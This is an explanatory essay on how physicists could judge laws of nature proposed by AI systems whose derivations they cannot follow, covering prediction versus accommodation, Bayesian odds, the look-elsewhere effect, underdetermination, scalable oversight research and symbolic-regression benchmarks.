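# How scientists could verify physical laws proposed by AI systems they cannot follow

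## The problem of checking a law one cannot follow

Physicists normally accept a new law of nature after comparing its predictions with measurements and checking the reasoning behind it for mistakes. AI systems could make the second check impossible. By late 2026 they were carrying out research-level calculations in theoretical physics and producing mathematical proofs longer than anyone will read. One of them may eventually propose a law through reasoning that no physicist can follow.

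Suppose a group of physicists asks an AI system what sets the temperature at which certain materials become superconducting. The system returns a thousand-page derivation and a one-line formula that gives the temperature from three measurable properties of the material. The formula fits every material in the literature. A few specialists read the first forty pages of the derivation and find no error. Then they reach a definition that none of them has seen, and nearly every later page depends on it. The group still has to decide whether to build on the formula, spend a year testing it in the laboratory, or put it aside.

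Part of their difficulty is that they do not know what kind of result they have. A physical law is a general statement, usually an equation, about how measurable quantities depend on one another, and physicists expect it to hold in cases that nobody has measured yet. Newton's inverse-square law of gravitation is an example. A theory is a wider body of concepts and assumptions from which physicists derive many laws and explain why they hold. For example, general relativity yields Newton's law as an approximation where gravity is weak and things move slowly. A fitted model is a formula or program with adjustable numbers that someone has tuned to match a set of data. It can be useless outside the range of those data even if it is excellent within it. A proof is a chain of logical steps from stated assumptions to a conclusion. It guarantees the conclusion if the assumptions hold, but it cannot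 show that assumptions about nature do hold. The superconductor formula could be a law or a fitted model that looks like one, and nobody can read the thousand pages that would settle which it is.

### Three ways of being unable to follow

Sometimes scientists cannot follow how the model itself works. A neural network stores what it has learned as a huge collection of numbers, and nobody can tell from them how it arrives at a given answer. Malone's *AI's black box problem* describes how particle physicists have worked with such models for years. In the search for the Higgs boson, machine learning separated rare signals from common background events, and without it the same sensitivity would have required between 15% and 125% more data. David Sutherland, a theorist at the University of Glasgow, told Malone that being able to reproduce a model's outputs matters more than being able to interpret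 them. That seems right for a tool that sorts collisions, because physicists can test it on events whose nature they already know, and for a written derivation, because readers can check it line by line whatever produced it. Not knowing how a model works is a bigger problem when it gives a prediction without an argument.

A derivation can also be too long to follow, even if every step is elementary. *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, puts the recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, at about 17 million lines of code. Someone reading a line a second, day and night, would need more than six months. The same article gives 1,147 pages for an AI proof about Yang–Mills theory, which is closer to the imagined case. Machines also write faster than people read. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*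 (Kagan-Kans, 2026) mentions a Turkish physicist whose doctoral thesis rested on a year's work and 500 pages of hand calculation. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced the core of it in ten hours.

An argument can also be hard to follow because its concepts are unfamiliar. Some experts fear that they will soon be unable to understand what computers prove, according to Estadão's *Físicos correm contra a IA para resolver mistérios do Universo*, a Portuguese version of a New York Times report by Kenneth Chang. The article compares them to Isaac Newton, who invented calculus but would still struggle if someone suddenly showed him this century's mathematics. A shorter argument would not help Newton much, because a reader with no feel for the objects in an argument cannot follow even ten lines of it. He could presumably have learned modern mathematics with a few years and good teachers,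 whereas no amount of learning makes 17 million lines readable.

### Three questions about a proposed law

"Should we believe it?" runs together several questions that need different kinds of evidence:

- Is the law true of the world?
- Does it follow from what its proposer assumes?
- Do people know what the law means and why it holds?

The answers can come apart, and in the history of physics they often have.

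In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found that the formula $\lambda = B\,n^2/(n^2-4)$, with $B$ about 364.5 nanometers and $n = 3, 4, 5, 6$, gives the wavelengths of the four visible lines in the spectrum of hydrogen. The formula also worked for further lines in the ultraviolet. It was correct as far as anyone could measure, but physicists had no theory that produced it until Niels Bohr's model of the atom in 1913.

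The Rayleigh–Jeans law is the reverse case. Classical physics implies that the light inside a hot cavity at temperature $T$ has an energy density per unit frequency of $8\pi\nu^2 kT/c^3$ at frequency $\nu$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $c$ the speed of light. The derivation is sound, and the result agrees with measurements at low frequencies. But the expression grows without limit as the frequency increases, so the total energy in the cavity would be infinite. Rereading the derivation would not have exposed the error, because the error was in the assumptions.

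A result can also be true and properly derived without people understanding why it comes out as it does. In 2008 physicists used supercomputers to calculate the mass of the proton from quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force, and came within a few percent of the measured value. They know roughly where the mass comes from, which is mostly the energy of the quarks and gluons inside, but nobody can show on a blackboard why it isn't, say, a third larger.

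An experiment could confirm the superconductor formula without checking its derivation, and verifying the derivation would not show whether real materials obey the formula. Either check could succeed without helping the physicists understand superconductivity any better.

### A dispute over a derivation, November 2026

*An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, by the Stanford physicist Chandrasekaran (2026), proposed a quantum theory of gravity and prompted a dispute over whether its conclusion follows from its assumptions. Chandrasekaran led the project but, in the acknowledgements, credits several of the calculations and proofs to months of back-and-forth work with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, totaling about 400 million tokens (fragments of words).

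One central claim is about a causal diamond, the region of spacetime between a cone of light spreading out from one event and a cone of light closing in on a later one. Chandrasekaran argues that a diamond of bounded size has only finitely many independent quantum states, and uses this to obtain the entropy of black holes. The size is bounded by a limit on a "clock" that runs along the light rays of the first cone until they meet the second.

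Within days, Mogni (2026) replied in *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"*, pointing out that the argument needs two steps and arguing that neither is established. The first step is to show that some states have a clock reading below the limit. Chandrasekaran's estimate for this works at a fixed, finite resolution. Mogni proves that in a simplified version of the theory, the lowest possible reading rises past any limit as the resolution becomes finer, until no states are left below it. Whether this also happens in the full theory is open. The second step is to show that only finitely many such states exist. The argument relies on certain sums over states converging, but gives no independent reason why they should. For the most basic of these sums, convergence is equivalent to there being finitely many states, so assuming convergence amounts to assuming the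 conclusion.

The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim had already made much the same complaint of circularity. Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, also suggests checking whether such a theory gives the right black-hole entropy by counting microscopic states, whether it has the symmetry of general relativity, and whether it reduces to general relativity in the classical limit. A reader can apply these three checks quickly, without following every page, but they can only rule a theory out, since a wrong theory might pass all three. For a fuller assessment, Oppenheim used a group of Claude agents, which listed 21 known obstacles to this approach and concluded that the paper under review solves one, avoids seven, assumes away six and does not mention the other seven. Oppenheim knows the field well enough to trust the overall picture but had not checked every detail of the agents'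 work, so the verdict on one AI system's mathematics rested partly on another AI system's unchecked work.

The objections are that the proof has gaps, which further work might fill, so they don't show that the theory is false. Specialists could find the gaps because the paper is short enough for them to read and written in language they understand. If the same gaps had been on page 700 of a derivation that used newly invented concepts, probably no one would have found them in a week.

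### Scalable oversight, and when checking is easier than finding

AI safety researchers study the general form of this problem as scalable oversight, which covers methods by which people, or weaker AI systems, judge the work of a more capable system. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 of using limited human oversight effectively when training AI models, and Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2022 of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The first definition concerns a shortage of time and the second a shortage of ability. *LLM Wardens* (2026) also treats the volume of output and the gap in capability as separate difficulties. Time is the main problem when a derivation is too long, but when it uses unfamiliar concepts the main problem is ability,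 and adding reviewers with the same training would not help much.

Scalable oversight rests on the hope that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 takes some trial and error, but checking that 89 times 97 is 8,633 takes one multiplication. Many problems in physics are similar. A solution to a differential equation may take months to discover, but anyone can check it by substituting it back into the equation. Several methods aim to make harder tasks easier to check too. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes proposals to split a difficult evaluation into simpler parts that people can judge and recombine, and reports that supervising the steps of mathematical reasoning can work better than supervising final answers alone. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) favors this step-by-step approach where each step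 has an answer that one can verify on its own, but notes that open-ended work often has no such answers. These methods are still mostly research proposals. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

The checker's advantage shrinks in several ways when the claim is a law of nature. A single multiplication shows whether a factorization is correct, but no finite set of measurements can prove a law, because a law covers an unlimited number of cases. Estadão reports that theorists regularly produce competing, often contradictory ideas that all fit the known results.

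Derivations have a different weakness: one bad step can ruin everything after it. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on unpublished research problems. One model made a sign error early in a set of linked calculations, and the error spread through the set. Spot checks are therefore weak protection. If a thousand-page derivation contains a single mistake, a reader who checks ten pages at random has a 99% chance of missing it.

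Experts also make mistakes when they check answers. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers as wrong, then found that the errors were in the experts' own solutions. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who had written one of the faulty solutions, told Kagan-Kans that he now sends the model about one of his old papers a day and that it comments on nearly every one. Those comments may not all identify real errors. But even for work that experts can follow, an expert review that finds no errors has always been a weaker guarantee than it sounds.

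Sometimes scientists cannot make the decisive measurement. A second Chinese article, 虎嗅网's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), gives the example of quantum gravity, where observing the effects would require machines far beyond present technology, so an AI system can generate consistent theories that nobody can test.

### Where things stood in late 2026

The imagined case has not happened yet, but the calculating part of it is near. On the benchmark that Chandra and colleagues published in October 2026, the best agent solved all but one of the 50 problems. They describe these as "turn-the-crank" problems, though, in which known techniques extend a known result, and they write that autonomous agents have not achieved a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Their explanation is that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after someone has constructed a theory, asked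 a good question of it, and turned that question into something one can calculate. They also report, as an impression from experience and not a forecast, that agents are poor at changing direction when a problem proves too hard and tend to fix on details that a physicist would find uninteresting.

Nothing newer changes that picture. A human author was in charge of the November quantum gravity paper, and 虎嗅网 reported on December 4, 2026, that AI had still not led a major discovery in physics. In August, before the benchmark, Dumé (2026) reported in *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam* that an AI model had helped a physicist past a mathematical obstacle.

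Nobody has had to decide whether to believe a law of nature that an AI system found and no physicist could follow. The evidence on how such a decision might go comes largely from related cases: programs that rediscover known laws from data, predictions of protein structures, laboratory tests of machine-made proposals, computer-checked proofs in mathematics, and experiments in which a weaker judge assesses a stronger system. In many of these cases, someone already had the right answer or a reliable way to get it, but scientists may have neither for a new law.

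## What a successful prediction establishes

Suppose the imagined superconductor formula predicts the transition temperatures of three materials that nobody has made yet. Three laboratories then make them and find that all three predictions are right. How strongly this success supports the formula depends on how likely it would have been if the formula were wrong, which is harder to estimate for a machine's proposal than for a colleague's.

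### Why prediction earns trust

In the 19th century, William Whewell argued that luck could not explain a theory's success in predicting something surprising, so the theory had to be true. John Stuart Mill disagreed and thought such successes served to impress "the ignorant vulgar", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts.

Karl Popper held that a confirmation counts only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that people without the theory would have expected to fail. For example, general relativity implied that starlight passing the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, about twice the figure derived from Newtonian physics, and astronomers could check this during the 1919 eclipse. But Popper did not think that passing a test makes a theory probable. In his view, scientists reject a theory that fails and tentatively keep one that survives.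 This gives physicists a reason to drop an opaque law that fails, but no measure of how far to rely on one that passes.

Imre Lakatos, who developed Popper's approach, judged theories by how they change over time. A theory's supporters protect its central claims by adjusting the assumptions around them, and Lakatos counted this as progress only if the new versions predicted new facts and some of those predictions came true. This standard suits opaque models because retraining can remove almost any known error. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* that a predictor with no explicit structure never faces the kind of crisis that overturns theories, since its makers can always re-optimize it. By Lakatos's standard, retraining a model to fit results it previously got wrong is progress only if the retrained model also predicts something new correctly.

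Deborah Mayo's notion of a severe test is probably the most useful here, because one can try to quantify severity. A test is severe to the extent that a hypothesis would be unlikely to pass it if the hypothesis were false. Predicting that a new superconductor's transition temperature will be within 0.5 kelvin of 41.3 kelvin is a much better test than predicting that it will be below 100 kelvin, which barely tests a hypothesis because it is true of most known superconductors.

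### Predicting a fact or fitting it afterwards

Balmer would have arrived at the same hydrogen formula, and it would have agreed with the data equally well, if he had fitted it to the ultraviolet lines from the start instead of comparing it with them later. It isn't obvious why the order should matter, but Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, lists Leibniz, Huygens, Whewell, Peirce, Duhem and Popper among the many people who have thought it does. The economist John Maynard Keynes disagreed and called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have other grounds for it, and that those grounds account for prediction's apparent advantage.

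Maher's best-known argument on the other side is a thought experiment. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and predicts that toss 100 will be heads. Another writes down the same 100 results before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Both predict heads for toss 100, but the second person's prediction deserves far more trust. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in $6\times10^{29}$, so the second person almost certainly has a reliable method. The philosopher Marc Lange pointed out that the difference in trust nearly vanishes if the tosses alternate between heads and tails, because then anyone can see the pattern.

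Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober give a more practical reason to prefer prediction. Measurements contain errors, and a formula adjusted to match them too closely partly fits those errors. This is called overfitting, and nobody can do it with data they haven't seen. But if scientists can score two formulas directly, for fit and for the number of adjustable constants, Hitchcock and Sober think it no longer matters how anyone arrived at them.

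On both accounts, successful prediction is a sign of something else, such as a reliable method or the absence of overfitting. Such signs matter most when people cannot check for these things directly. Physicists can count the constants in the one-line superconductor formula, but they may not know how many other formulas the system discarded or which measurements it was trained on. They therefore have good reason to insist on blind predictions, which are fixed before the person or system making them has access to the result. Predicting a measurement published before the system's training ended does not count as blind, even if nobody pointed the system to that measurement.

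Data can support a claim that was fitted to them. If a teacher calculates a class's average test score from the students' scores, the claim "the average is 512" is built from the data and is still beyond doubt. Mayo uses an example like this to argue against a ban on all fitting. John Worrall's example from optics shows the limits of such support. When light from a sodium lamp passes through two slits, it makes a pattern of bright and dark fringes, from which a physicist can calculate the light's wavelength. The fringes support that value for anyone who already accepts that light is a wave, but they give little support to the wave theory itself, since the physicist used them to set a number that the theory had left open. If the same wavelength correctly predicts the pattern behind a single slit, the wave theory does gain support.

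### Three successes in numbers

Bayes' theorem turns these considerations into arithmetic. For a law $L$ and evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(L\mid E)}{P(\text{not }L\mid E)}=\frac{P(L)}{P(\text{not }L)}\times\frac{P(E\mid L)}{P(E\mid \text{not }L)}.$$

Evidence multiplies the odds that a law is true by how many times more likely that evidence is if the law is true than if it is false.

Suppose nobody has read the derivation of the superconductor formula, and the odds that the formula is true start at 1 to 100. Each of the three predictions is certain to succeed if the formula is true, and has a 1 in 50 chance of succeeding, independently of the others, if it is false. One success multiplies the odds by 50, and three multiply them by $50^3 = 125{,}000$. After three successes, the odds are 1,250 to 1, a probability of over 99.9%.

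That answer depends heavily on the starting odds. If the formula had started at 1 to a million, the same successes would leave it at 1 to 8. The starting odds are largely a guess, because nobody knows how often the theories that scientists propose are true. Barnes (2022) also mentions this gap in *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*. For AI systems that can propose laws by the thousand, the proportion of true ones might be very low. The answer depends just as much on whether the three successes are independent. If the three materials are close chemical relatives, so that a formula right about one will be right about the others, the three successes count as little more than one. With the original starting odds, multiplying by 50 instead of 125,000 leaves the odds at 1 to 2.

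### What a large search does to the same evidence

Now suppose that the three temperatures were already on record, and that the system tried 100,000 wrong formulas against them and reported one that passed. Each wrong formula had a 1 in 125,000 chance of passing by luck, so on average 0.8 of them would pass. The chance that at least one passes is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{125{,}000}\right)^{100{,}000}\approx 0.55.$$

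The system would more likely than not have had a success to report even if no formula it tried was true.

The odds can also account for the search. Suppose the odds were 1 to 100 that the true law was anywhere among the candidates, with no reason to favor one candidate over another. Each then started at about 1 to 10 million. Multiplying by 125,000 brings the reported formula to about 1 to 80, barely better than the first formula's 1 to 100 before any test. Three new successful predictions, as risky as the old ones and independent of them, would raise the reported formula's odds to about 1,500 to 1. The successes that came out of the search provide almost no support for it, but they do no harm if new tests follow.

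Particle physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. In the 1960s they looked for new particles as bumps in histograms, and many of the particles they announced later disappeared. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) recounts Arthur Rosenfeld's 1968 explanation. Physicists measure the size of a bump in standard deviations, written $\sigma$, and chance alone produces one of at least 4$\sigma$ about once in 32,000 tries. Rosenfeld estimated that the field was inspecting at least 100,000 potential bumps a year, so several 4$\sigma$ "discoveries" would occur by chance each year. At 5$\sigma$, now the usual threshold for claiming a discovery, the same number of bumps would produce a false one about every 35 years. Physicists could not rely on their own judgment to screen out chance bumps. A program called GAME hid an experimenter's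 real histogram among a hundred simulated ones that contained no particle. In its first use, the experimenter picked out two simulated histograms as significant and dismissed the real one.

When physicists know how widely they searched, they can correct for it. At the discovery of the Higgs boson, the ATLAS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider found a 5.9$\sigma$ signal at one mass. Allowing for the other masses at which a bump could have appeared made a fluke about a hundred times more likely and reduced the signal to 5.1$\sigma$, still above the threshold. With flexible machine-learning models the search is hidden, because fitting the model to the data amounts to choosing among a huge number of possible patterns that nobody has listed. Even an explicit search can be much larger than 100,000. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, 2022) scored 5.2 million trial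 formulas. If each had a 1 in 125,000 chance of passing by luck, about 42 wrong ones would pass.

Anyone who wants others to believe a machine-made law should therefore keep a log of the search, including the candidates the system tried and dropped, the runs the operators abandoned, and the data they used to choose among candidates. A raw count of candidates will usually overstate the problem, since similar formulas pass or fail together. If no count is possible, the operators can run the whole system on artificial data that contain no law and record how often it reports one. Grosso and colleagues describe this as the standard remedy in particle physics, though it takes a lot of computation when every run means retraining a model.

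The operators should then fix the law, including all its constants, and decide which tests will count. A group that tries the formula on twenty new materials and publishes only the three successes is still searching for data that fit. Finally, the operators should test the law on data that played no part in choosing it. The easy way is to hold back some of the existing measurements, but this leaves less data for finding the law, and it fails if the system has already had access to the measurements held back.

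### Laws that the data cannot tell apart

Many false laws predict test results well, but the figure of 1 in 50 depends on the further assumption that they predict them badly. If a rival law agrees with the true one wherever anyone has measured, it will almost certainly pass a test there, and its success is no evidence about which of the two is right. Philosophers call this underdetermination. The simplest example is that infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, so adding another point never narrows them to one.

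Computers can now produce such rivals. The standard model of cosmology gives the expansion rate of the universe, $H$, through the Friedmann equation,

$$H^2 = H_0^2\left(\Omega_\Lambda+\Omega_m(1+z)^3\right),$$

where $H_0$ is the present rate, $\Omega_\Lambda$ and $\Omega_m$ are the shares of dark energy and matter, and the redshift $z$ grows as one looks further into the past. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, describes a search through every formula up to a certain length, with a score that rewards both accuracy and brevity. On 32 measurements from aging galaxies, 38 formulas scored better than the Friedmann equation. On 1,590 exploding stars, 36 did, and the winner was $H^2=\theta_0(1+z)^{1+z}$, with a single constant $\theta_0$.

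Desmond does not conclude that cosmologists have the wrong equation. Over the limited range of the data, the rivals behave almost identically, so the score favors whichever is shorter. Outside that range, they diverge. At a redshift of 10, the winning formula gives an $H^2$ about 700 million times larger than the Friedmann equation does, if both start from the same present expansion rate and matter makes up 30% of the total. Desmond reports a similar case from galaxy dynamics, in which a search on artificial data generated from a known formula favored formulas that behave differently from it at low accelerations. The data covered too narrow a range and were too noisy for the search to identify the original formula.

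The most useful tests are those for which the surviving rival laws predict different results. A blind prediction within the range already tested may be nearly useless, even if it is accurate to several decimal places.

Philip Kitcher argued that critics should produce a rival theory before asking scientists to doubt a good one. For short formulas, an exhaustive search can now meet that demand. Kyle Stanford points instead to the history of physics as a reason to worry about rivals nobody has found. The evidence for Newton's mechanics turned out to support relativity equally well, though nobody in Newton's time had conceived of relativity. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, argues that the general worry is overblown because it rests on too poor an account of how evidence works. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin make the related point that two theories with the same observable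 consequences can still differ in their support, for example because one follows from a broader theory that has evidence of its own. That seems right, but nobody can claim such support for an opaque law if nobody can follow how it connects to accepted physics.

Underdetermination also affects failed predictions. The physicist Pierre Duhem observed that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because a physicist always needs further assumptions to derive a prediction from it, including some about the instruments. A failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which. W. V. O. Quine extended this to all knowledge, arguing that people can keep any belief if they change enough of their others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates the problem with two planets. When Uranus strayed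 from the orbit that Newton's theory implied, astronomers kept the theory, guessed that there was an eighth planet, and found Neptune in 1846. They also proposed a new planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, but Vulcan did not exist and the error was in Newton's theory.

The astronomers could list the assumptions behind their calculation and change them one at a time. If the superconductor formula fails on a fourth material, the physicists may not know whether the sample was impure, the formula does not apply to that class of materials, or the formula is false. The thousand pages might contain the answer, but not in a form the physicists can use.

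### Why standards of evidence differ

Fields of physics differ in all the quantities that went into the example: the starting odds, the size of the search and the chance of being misled. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, argued that one threshold for every discovery is therefore too crude and, to provoke discussion, suggested different ones. A few of them:

| Claim | Degree of surprise | Places a fluke could appear | Risk of systematic error | Suggested threshold |
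|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarks produced singly | None | One | Low | 3$\sigma$ |
| Higgs boson | Medium | Many masses | Medium | 5$\sigma$ |
| Gravitational waves | None | Enormous number | High | 7$\sigma$ |
| Neutrinos faster than light | Enormous | One | High | More than 8$\sigma$ |

A systematic error, such as one caused by a miscalibrated thermometer, shifts all the measurements together, so averaging repeated measurements does not remove it. Lyons calculates that if physicists have underestimated such errors by a factor of two, a 5$\sigma$ result is really a 2.5$\sigma$ one, and a fluke becomes about 20,000 times more likely. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) points out that an error nobody has allowed for can create a false discovery at any level of significance.

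The remedies depend on what each field can do. *Physics Is Different* (Smidt, 2026) notes that collider physicists have huge numbers of collisions under nearly identical conditions. At the LIGO observatory, a gravitational-wave measurement counts only if both of its widely separated detectors record the wave. Astrophysicists cannot repeat the events they observe. Materials scientists have plenty of data, but the data are patchy and come from many techniques, no two of which measure exactly the same thing. The superconductor formula belongs to materials science, so a fourth and fifth success from different laboratories, using different methods, would probably support it more than a hundred repetitions in one laboratory.

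A high threshold also protects only against claiming an effect when there is none. Lyons gives an example in which known physics predicts 10 events, a new theory predicts 100, and the experiment finds 31. That is more than 5$\sigma$ above 10, so by the usual rule it counts as evidence against known physics. But 31 is even further from 100, and the result is about 100 million times more probable under known physics than under the new theory. Evidence against the old law therefore supports a machine's law only if that law predicted the observed result.

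### The reply that prediction is all science ever had

Some people would say that this holds machines to a higher standard than Newton. Every physicist could follow Newton's derivations, and his theory was still false, though it led astronomers to Neptune. Shalyt and colleagues mention the optics of Euclid, Ptolemy and Ibn al-Haytham, which described the bending of light well despite wrong ideas about how vision works. On this view, readable derivations never protected science from false theories. Scientists kept the theories that predicted well, and they can do the same with opaque laws.

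The philosopher Bas van Fraassen developed the most careful version of this position. He holds that science aims for empirically adequate theories, meaning theories whose implications about observable events are all true. In his view, believing more than that, for instance that the hidden mechanism is real, adds risk without making the theory more useful. Realists answer that a long run of surprising successes would be a miracle if a theory were not at least roughly true. Their opponents point to false theories that had such runs, including Ptolemy's astronomy. Shalyt and colleagues prefer theories that people can understand, but they concede that accurate prediction without explanation may be the best anyone can hope for in some fields, where processes at different scales cannot be treated separately.

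Much of this seems right, and it shows that scientists need not read a derivation before using its result. But empirical adequacy covers all observable events, including those not yet measured, while a record of success covers only the tests already done. Van Fraassen accepts this gap as the smallest risk that still allows full use of a theory. The size of that risk depends on how many candidates the system tried and which rivals have not been ruled out. So a physicist who cares only about prediction needs the search log and the fresh tests as much as a realist does.

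A formula with a good record on fresh tests is enough for choosing which material to make next, since researchers will soon discover any mistake in the laboratory. That record gives engineers less reason to trust the formula at pressures that no laboratory can reach, because it includes no tests at those pressures.

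## Tests on laws whose answer is already known

Before anyone tests a machine-made law, the odds that it is true are usually a guess. Researchers can estimate them better by giving the system that proposed the law problems whose answers they already know and counting how often it finds those answers. Most such tests involve symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits data.

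### How a program searches for a formula

Suppose a program receives a table of the masses, speeds and kinetic energies of many moving bodies and has to find the formula that connects them. The user first chooses the variables, some adjustable constants, and operations such as addition, multiplication and square roots. The program combines these into candidate formulas. Three variables and the four operations of arithmetic give about 31 million formulas with five operations and about 3 quadrillion with ten, though many are equivalent. *L2G-SR* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that finding the best formula is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows a fast method that always succeeds.

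Most programs therefore search by trial and selection. They start with random formulas, adjust the constants in each one to fit the data as closely as possible, and measure the remaining error. Then they discard the worst formulas, alter or combine the best ones, and repeat the process thousands of times.

A longer formula can nearly always fit the data more closely, even if only by fitting the noise. The program therefore keeps the most accurate formula it has found at each length, and the user chooses from that list. A common rule is to stop where extra length no longer improves accuracy much. Suppose the best formula with 5 symbols has an error of 0.2, the best with 7 has an error of 0.002, and the best with 12 has an error of 0.0019. The first two extra symbols cut the error a hundredfold and the next five cut it by only 5%, so the rule selects the formula with 7. This protects against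 overfitting, but it will select the wrong formula if the true law is long and the data are too poor to show that it fits better.

Filters from physics can shrink the search. Energy has the units of mass times speed squared, so if the variables are the mass $m$, the speed $v$ and the speed of light $c$, every admissible formula has the form

$$E = m v^2 f(v/c),$$

and the program only has to find a function $f$ of one quantity. Symmetry narrows it further: a body has the same energy whether it moves left or right, so $f$ must not change when $v$ becomes $-v$.

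But a filter is only as good as the assumptions behind it. If the user leaves $c$ off the list of variables, because nothing in the table suggests that light matters, the units allow only a constant times $mv^2$. The program will then return Newton's formula, $\tfrac12 mv^2$, and cannot return the correct one from Einstein's special relativity,

$$E = mc^2\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}}-1\right).$$

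### A good fit that misleads

Including $c$ may not help either. Suppose no body in the table moves faster than 1% of the speed of light, or about 3,000 kilometers per second. The table below shows how far Newton's formula falls short of the relativistic energy, with and without the first correction term.

| Formula | Shortfall at 1% of light speed | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac12 mv^2$ | 0.0075% | 19% | 69% |
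| $\tfrac12 mv^2\left(1+\tfrac34 v^2/c^2\right)$ | 0.0000006% | 4% | 50% |

If each measurement has a random error of 0.1%, physicists would need about 4,400 measurements at the top speed to separate Newton's formula from Einstein's at 5$\sigma$, and their systematic errors would have to be far smaller than 0.0075%. Both formulas fit any ordinary data set equally well, so a program that favors short formulas will select Newton's, which is the correct choice by that criterion. But the quality of the fit does not show that Newton's formula is 19% wrong at half the speed of light.

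This is an everyday case of underdetermination, and one measurement at half the speed of light, accurate to 1%, would resolve it. An electron reaches 1% of light speed after acceleration through about 26 volts, and half of light speed after about 79,000 volts, roughly what a hospital X-ray machine uses. But someone has to suspect that speed matters before choosing to measure at that speed.

### From BACON to language models

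In the late 1970s Pat Langley, who later worked with Herbert Simon and others on the project, wrote a program called BACON that found laws with a few simple rules. If two quantities rise together, BACON computes their ratio. If one rises while the other falls, it computes their product. If some combination stays constant, BACON reports it as a law. Given each planet's distance from the Sun, $D$, and the time it takes to complete an orbit, $P$, these rules lead to Kepler's third law in three steps:

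| Planet | $D$ (Earth = 1) | $P$ (years) | $D/P$ | $D^2/P$ | $D^3/P^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun, $D$, and its orbital period, $P$, rise together, so BACON computed $D/P$. This ratio falls as $D$ rises, so the program multiplied the two to get $D^2/P$. That rises as $D/P$ falls, so it multiplied those two and got $D^3/P^2$, which is constant. BACON was given clean data on the two quantities that matter, whereas Kepler had to work out which quantities to compare.

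AI Feynman, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020, added filters. It checks units first, then trains a neural network on the data and uses it to look for symmetries. For example, if the output depends on two positions only through the distance between them, the program replaces the two positions with that distance. It recovered all 100 equations in a test set from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while the best earlier software recovered 71. PySR, a free program by Miles Cranmer, evolves several populations of formulas side by side, and many scientists now use it on their own data.

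In newer systems, a language model proposes the formulas. Because it was trained on a great deal of physics, its guesses tend to be plausible. In L2G-SR, one language model analyzes where a candidate goes wrong and suggests four revisions, a second writes them out as formulas, and conventional software fits the constants and removes terms that contribute little. Huang, Wang and colleagues also added a score for structure. They trained a neural network on 91.9 million pairs of formulas to estimate, from the data alone, how much a candidate's structure differs from that of the hidden formula. They did this because a candidate's error can be a misleading guide to its structure. Near zero, $x - x^3/6$ is almost identical to $\sin x$ but has the wrong structure, while $e^{1.05x}$ has the same structure as $e^x$ and can still be far off. In one physics problem, the system revised a candidate whose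 error was 21 times that of an alternative but whose estimated structure was better, and the revision was almost exactly right.

The system was tested on LLM-SRBench, a set of 240 equations, using a language model small enough to run on a single graphics card. It found formulas accurate to within 1% for 89% of the physics problems, compared with 27% for the best earlier method. But these figures leave out the worst 5% of data points for each equation, and an accurate formula need not be the right one. The measure of structure is also lenient, because it ignores numerical exponents and so treats an inverse-square law and an inverse-cube law as the same.

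### Textbook laws and altered ones

A language model can also pass such a test by remembering the answer. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Saveliev, Holt and colleagues, 2026) warns that the Feynman equations are probably in the training data of modern models. Rewriting an equation, for instance by solving it for a different variable, only partly prevents this. In *NewtonBench*, Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested models on the 111 rewritten textbook equations in LLM-SRBench, giving them a description of the variables but no data. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 2% right and GPT-4.1 got 35%. The small model behind the L2G-SR results got only 4%, so memory probably explains little of that system's success, but nobody could be sure of that with a larger model.

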